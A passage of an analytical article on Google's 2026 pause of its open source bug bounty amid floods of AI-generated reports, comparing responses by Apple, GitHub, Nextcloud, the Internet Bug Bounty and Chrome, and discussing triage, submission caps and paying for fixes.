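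Google could check some product vulnerabilities in its open source projects this way too. To report a flaw in an HTML sanitizer, the researcher would send only a piece of text. A program would pass it through the sanitizer, open the result in a browser and see whether a script ran. For path traversal, the program could put a file outside the permitted folder and see whether the library returned its contents. Each project would need its own test, but Google wouldn't need tests for all 5,000 repositories, because since April it has rewarded product vulnerabilities only in its top two tiers.

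These tests can't show whether a default is bad or a design is insecure. They also can't show whether any real application uses a library the way the test does. Apple has less of this problem because it controls the whole device.

Arntz would go further and have AI handle all submissions, passing on only those it can validate. Arntz expects this to annoy researchers, who would feel they were arguing with a chatbot and asking for a human. A bigger worry is that the AI would reject some real flaws. If Google received 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, and the AI passed 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the rest, reviewers would see 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones. At two hours per report, their work would fall from 2,000 hours to 280, but Google would miss five real flaws.

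These error rates are invented. A model that only reads reports might do much worse, because people can use other models to make their reports sound convincing. A model that has to reproduce the flaw would be harder to fool. Even a poor filter would let through some of the 50 valid reports that a complete stop would block.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and one researcher has tried to document Google's. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026) describes filing 95 reports with the bounty for Android and Google devices and earning $250 in total. Li-Yates compared the closed reports with the software Google later shipped and found that Google had fixed eight bugs whose reports it had originally closed as duplicates or as not vulnerabilities.

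This account is one side of a dispute and concerns a different bounty. A duplicate verdict can also be correct even if Google later fixes the bug, because someone else may have reported it first. But Li-Yates says Google admitted citing the wrong duplicate in one case, and lists more than a dozen other closed reports whose bugs are still in the code. If some of these complaints are right, a reviewer's rejection is not always good evidence that a report was invalid.

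### Does volume fall when the money goes?

At curl, the invented reports disappeared after the project stopped paying, but the total number of reports doubled. The Linux kernel is another reason to doubt that money is the main cause of the volume. Its security mailing list doesn't pay for reports, although some companies' bounties have covered kernel flaws. Yet Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

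In April, Google withdrew both money and credit for product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3 projects. This tested, perhaps unintentionally, whether people would keep reporting them without a reward. If people had stopped, Google would have had little reason to close those tiers to reports in October, though it may have wanted one rule for every project. Google could settle the question by publishing the number of reports it received in each tier before and after April.

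Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, ended its rewards on 22 April. In an email that ph00lt0 posted in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*, it told past reporters that generic AI reports were making it hard to spot the good ones. Nextcloud still accepts reports and credits people for valid ones, but reporters must verify the flaw by hand and send screenshots, according to heise's *Due to AI*. Nextcloud treats reports that show no effort as spam. Because it introduced these requirements as it stopped paying, either change could explain a later fall in junk reports.

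Node.js would make a better test because it stopped paying for reports but kept the same disclosure policy and response times, according to its post *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. If its team published monthly counts of bug reports, people could compare them with those of a similar project that still pays.

Intel's case is weaker evidence than many accounts suggest. Intel gave no reason for stopping, according to Downing's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel leállította a pénzes bug bounty programját* (2026) suggests that AI-generated reports may explain the decision, but adds that Intel is reviewing its reward criteria and that its competitor AMD has paused a similar programme. Intel may have stopped for the same reason as Nextcloud, but nobody outside the company seems to know.

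Ending payments probably discourages people who send unchecked reports in the hope of easy money, but it does much less to discourage people who want credit or who have found a real bug and want it fixed.

### Did the March rule get a fair trial?

The March rule required an OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch, but only for memory corruption in the top two tiers. Google has not published how many reports failed it.

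The rule should have made bad reports of this kind quick to reject, because a reviewer didn't need to study the code if a report named neither a fuzz target nor a merged patch. If Google's reviewers were still overloaded in September, most of the reports may have concerned other kinds of flaw, such as failed sanitizers, in which case Google could have extended the proof requirement to them. Or many reports may have met the requirement, in which case they described real crashes, although some may have been harmless. Or there may have been so many reports that even quick rejections took too much time. A limit on the number of reports per person would have helped with that.

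Google may have had good reasons not to extend the rule. Extending it would require new tests for other kinds of flaw, and the merged-patch route moves work to maintainers. But Google didn't explain why it went straight from a narrow rule to a complete stop.

Arntz argues that a pause gives Google time to introduce mandatory proofs of concept, evidence thresholds and rate limits. The programme already required proofs of concept and had an evidence threshold for some reports. Google could have added a rate limit without closing the channel for months.

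GitHub gave a broader rule more of a chance than Google did. In May, GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown said that submissions with no real security impact were inundating the team. GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept that demonstrates concrete impact, and asked people to validate AI-assisted findings before sending them. Researchers can also lose reputation on HackerOne for reporting a problem on GitHub's published list of ineligible findings. By August, GitHub had added a tiered system that separates verified researchers from everyone else, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The tiered system suggests that requiring proof wasn't enough for GitHub either, which supports part of Google's argument, but GitHub kept its bounty open.

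A Google project also illustrates a drawback of relying on fuzzing. *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* describes AI scanning at Perfetto, a Google tool that records and analyses what a computer is doing. Google's fuzzers had been testing Perfetto's C++ library for reading recordings, but they were rarely finding anything useful by the time AI scanning turned up the 17 bugs. An outsider who found one of these bugs might have had trouble reproducing it with an existing fuzz target unless they understood the code well enough to construct the right input.

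But most people use the library on recordings they made themselves, so hostile input isn't much of a concern. Google's bounty reviewers could reasonably have decided that some of the 17 had little security impact, even though the maintainers wanted to know about them.

### What a complete stop loses

Google rewarded 62 reports in 2025, only some of them for product vulnerabilities, so at that rate a six-month pause would block fewer than 31 rewarded reports. The number could be higher now that AI has made real flaws easier to find. Some finders will write to maintainers instead, so Google won't lose every report. The worst case matters more than the average, though, because a single flaw like the one in Log4j could do more damage than all the others together.

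Torvalds has pointed out that when someone finds a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too". This can be an argument for the pause, because Google's own agents may find the flaws outsiders would have reported. But attackers could find them too. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was also changing how quickly attackers exploit flaws. It also found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, according to SecurityWeek.

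Chambers makes the same objection to Apple's milder limits in *Capping bug bounty submissions is the wrong response in the AI era*: "Attackers don't have a submission cap, so neither should researchers." Chambers's example is Coldcard, a device for storing Bitcoin. In 2021 its makers introduced a mistake that made its secret keys easier to guess, and from late July 2026 thieves exploited that mistake to steal more than $116 million. Chambers believes that AI probably helped the thieves find it but gives no evidence. The theft shows how much damage an old, unnoticed bug can cause, but not that a bounty would have led someone to find the bug before the thieves did.

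Attackers also don't have to read anyone else's reports. If Google's reviewers spend all week on false alarms, keeping the form open won't help them find the real flaw among the reports before an attacker does. Chambers responds that companies with a triage problem need better triage, which is a good answer if they can improve it quickly.

The effect on careful researchers is also mixed. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, said that organisations were taking far longer to deal with legitimate reports and that "the joy of reporting vulnerabilities to bug bounties is quickly dissipating". Shah no longer expects to send original research to certain programmes that can't distinguish a contributor of ten years from someone with no credibility. He was complaining in May about open programmes, so doing nothing about the flood of reports would also have driven researchers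 away. But the October pause treats experienced researchers the same way as unknown submitters using chatbots.

Google could have made an exception for people whose reports it had previously rewarded, since it already knows who they are. Such an exception would have shut out newcomers, some of whom find serious flaws, but so does a complete stop. Google doesn't seem to have answered this objection, or the one about attackers, beyond directing researchers to its other programmes and promising an update.

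### Too many false reports, or too many real flaws?

GrapheneOS offers a different explanation for Google's difficulties, claiming that real vulnerabilities are overwhelming the company. According to Keverenge, GrapheneOS says the volume is also affecting how Google adapts Android's security fixes for older versions.

GrapheneOS builds on Android, so it can see when fixes arrive, but it can't see Google's queue of reports. It was also already in a dispute with Google. *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* (Rudra, 2026) reports that GrapheneOS accused the company in September of neglecting certain patches. This is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

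There is plenty of evidence that AI can find large numbers of real flaws. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to LWN's *Firefox*. Google's AI agents found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. In a white paper on defending against AI-driven attacks, Google warned that "manual patching processes become unsustainable" as the number of such discoveries grows.

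None of this contradicts what Google said about the OSS VRP. The programme could be receiving mostly bad reports while other teams struggle with real ones. If the same engineers handle both, an increase in real flaws would leave them less time for false reports, even if the number of false reports stayed the same.

Figures that Google probably already has could help separate the two explanations:

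| Measurement | If false reports are the main problem | If real flaws are the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that reviewers confirm | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Time from report to decision | Grows, because reviewers are busy disproving claims | May grow less |
| Time from confirmation to fix | Changes little | Grows |
| Confirmed flaws still waiting for a fix | Stay about level | Pile up |
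| Outside reports that match Google's own finds | Few | Many |

Google would need to publish these figures for the OSS VRP separately, since a backlog in Android is little evidence of one in Go or Angular. Outsiders can check some of this themselves by measuring how long public fixes in the flagship projects took, if the finder has published the date of the report.

Closing the channel is a much better response to false reports than to real ones. If most reports are false, Google avoids a lot of work and misses few real flaws. If there are more real flaws than Google can fix, the pause keeps its backlog from growing but leaves the flaws in the software, where attackers can find them.

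### What other organisations did instead

The Internet Bug Bounty has paid for reports of flaws in widely used open source software since 2013. HackerOne, which runs the program with pooled donations, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) said AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. It continued to process active submissions and offered qualifying projects free AI-assisted triage.

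Privacy Guides asked whether HackerOne was worried about sloppy reports or about too many good ones. The bounty's rules make the second more likely, because researchers could claim a reward only after a project's maintainers had confirmed, fixed and published the flaw. An invented report could waste the maintainers' time but could not earn a reward. HackerOne's pause also left projects' own reporting channels open, so its effect was different from that of Google's pause.

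Apple kept paying rewards and accepting reports but limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. It introduced the cap in June, with a 30-day cooling-off period, and confirmed it to the Financial Times in the summer. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. A cap like this makes people choose their best findings and doesn't hinder a careful researcher who has found one serious flaw, but it does little about thousands of people who each send one bad report.

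A submission cap can shut out a productive researcher, as Apple's did with Bynario, a company of seven people. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, including a series of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. It had reported eight vulnerabilities to Apple in 2025 and five in 2026 when Apple blocked further submissions. Apple began reviewing the findings after the Financial Times took an interest. A higher limit for researchers with a good record might have avoided this. Bynario could ask Apple for one, but Google offers no such exception for OSS VRP product vulnerabilities.

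Google took a different approach with Chrome and Android in the spring by changing its rewards. It cut the basic reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500, but pays more if an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards are now a tenth of what they were. Google kept the reward of up to $250,000 for a full chain of flaws that defeats Chrome's defences, and raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. It wanted to direct researchers towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

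In its Android rules, Google moved its Linux kernel focus to components it maintains itself, "unless there is concrete proof of exploitability" on Android or its devices. It could have made a similar exception to the October pause, so that a researcher with a working attack on Go or Angular could still submit it.

| Programme | Change in 2026 | Can outsiders still report? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
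| OSS VRP, product vulnerabilities | No new reports from October | Not through the programme, apart from the Cloud exception | Mostly invalid automated submissions |
| Internet Bug Bounty | No new claims from late March | Yes, to each project | Discovery outran fixing |
| Nextcloud | No rewards from April | Yes, after checking by hand | Low-effort AI reports |
| Apple | Cap on open reports from June | Yes, up to the cap | Growing volume of AI-generated reports |
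| Intel | No rewards by September | Yes | None given |
| Chrome | Lower standard rewards from spring | Yes | AI makes long write-ups easy, so proof matters more |

Redesigning the OSS VRP might not have been worth the effort to Google. In 2025 the programme paid out less than a tenth as much as Chrome's bounty, so Google had more reason to build special tools for Chrome. That would be an understandable business decision, but many people who never use Chrome also depend on Google's libraries for security.

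Google could easily have defended a pause of a few weeks to clear the queue, but a wait of at least three months, and perhaps six, before even an update is harder to justify. GitHub, Apple and Chrome all found ways to limit bad reports while still accepting good ones. Google may have figures showing that none of these methods would have worked for the OSS VRP, but without those figures the complete stop looks broader than necessary.

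### Paying for fixes

If finding flaws is getting easier and fixing them is not, it makes sense to spend more of the reward money on fixes. The Internet Bug Bounty was already doing this on a small scale, giving 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw. Google now strongly encourages Android researchers to include a patch, and it suggested the Patch Rewards Program as an alternative when it paused the OSS VRP. Torvalds asks people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the AI did.

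Paying only for merged patches ensures that rewards go to accepted work. Maintainers still have to review each patch, though, and a bad one can introduce a new flaw. The rule can also reward the wrong skill, because a researcher might need months to find a subtle flaw that a maintainer can fix in five minutes.

Google is trying to automate some of the repairs. The patches it has attached to OSS-Fuzz reports since July come from CodeMender, an AI agent made by Google DeepMind. The agent explores several explanations for a crash, looks for the underlying mistake and writes a patch. The system then tests the patch in isolation to check that the program compiles, the crash no longer happens and nothing else has broken.

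Google acknowledged that many AI-generated patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. It therefore sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out. The service only covers memory flaws in C and C++ that OSS-Fuzz has detected, so it wouldn't repair the broken sandbox in Angular or a flaw that no fuzz target reaches. But it addresses both false reports and slow repairs, because each report follows a crash and includes a patch.

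Maintainers outside Google need help too. In March, companies including Google, Anthropic, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation for open source security, according to CSO Online. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money and will use it to give maintainers AI tools for handling the reports they receive.

The fund is about 38 times what the OSS VRP paid in 2025, but Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser spoke of helping hundreds of thousands of projects. Split equally among just 100,000 projects, it would give each $125. Shared tools are therefore a better use of the money than small grants, though someone still has to decide what to do with their results. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" and said overworked maintainers need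 active help with triage.
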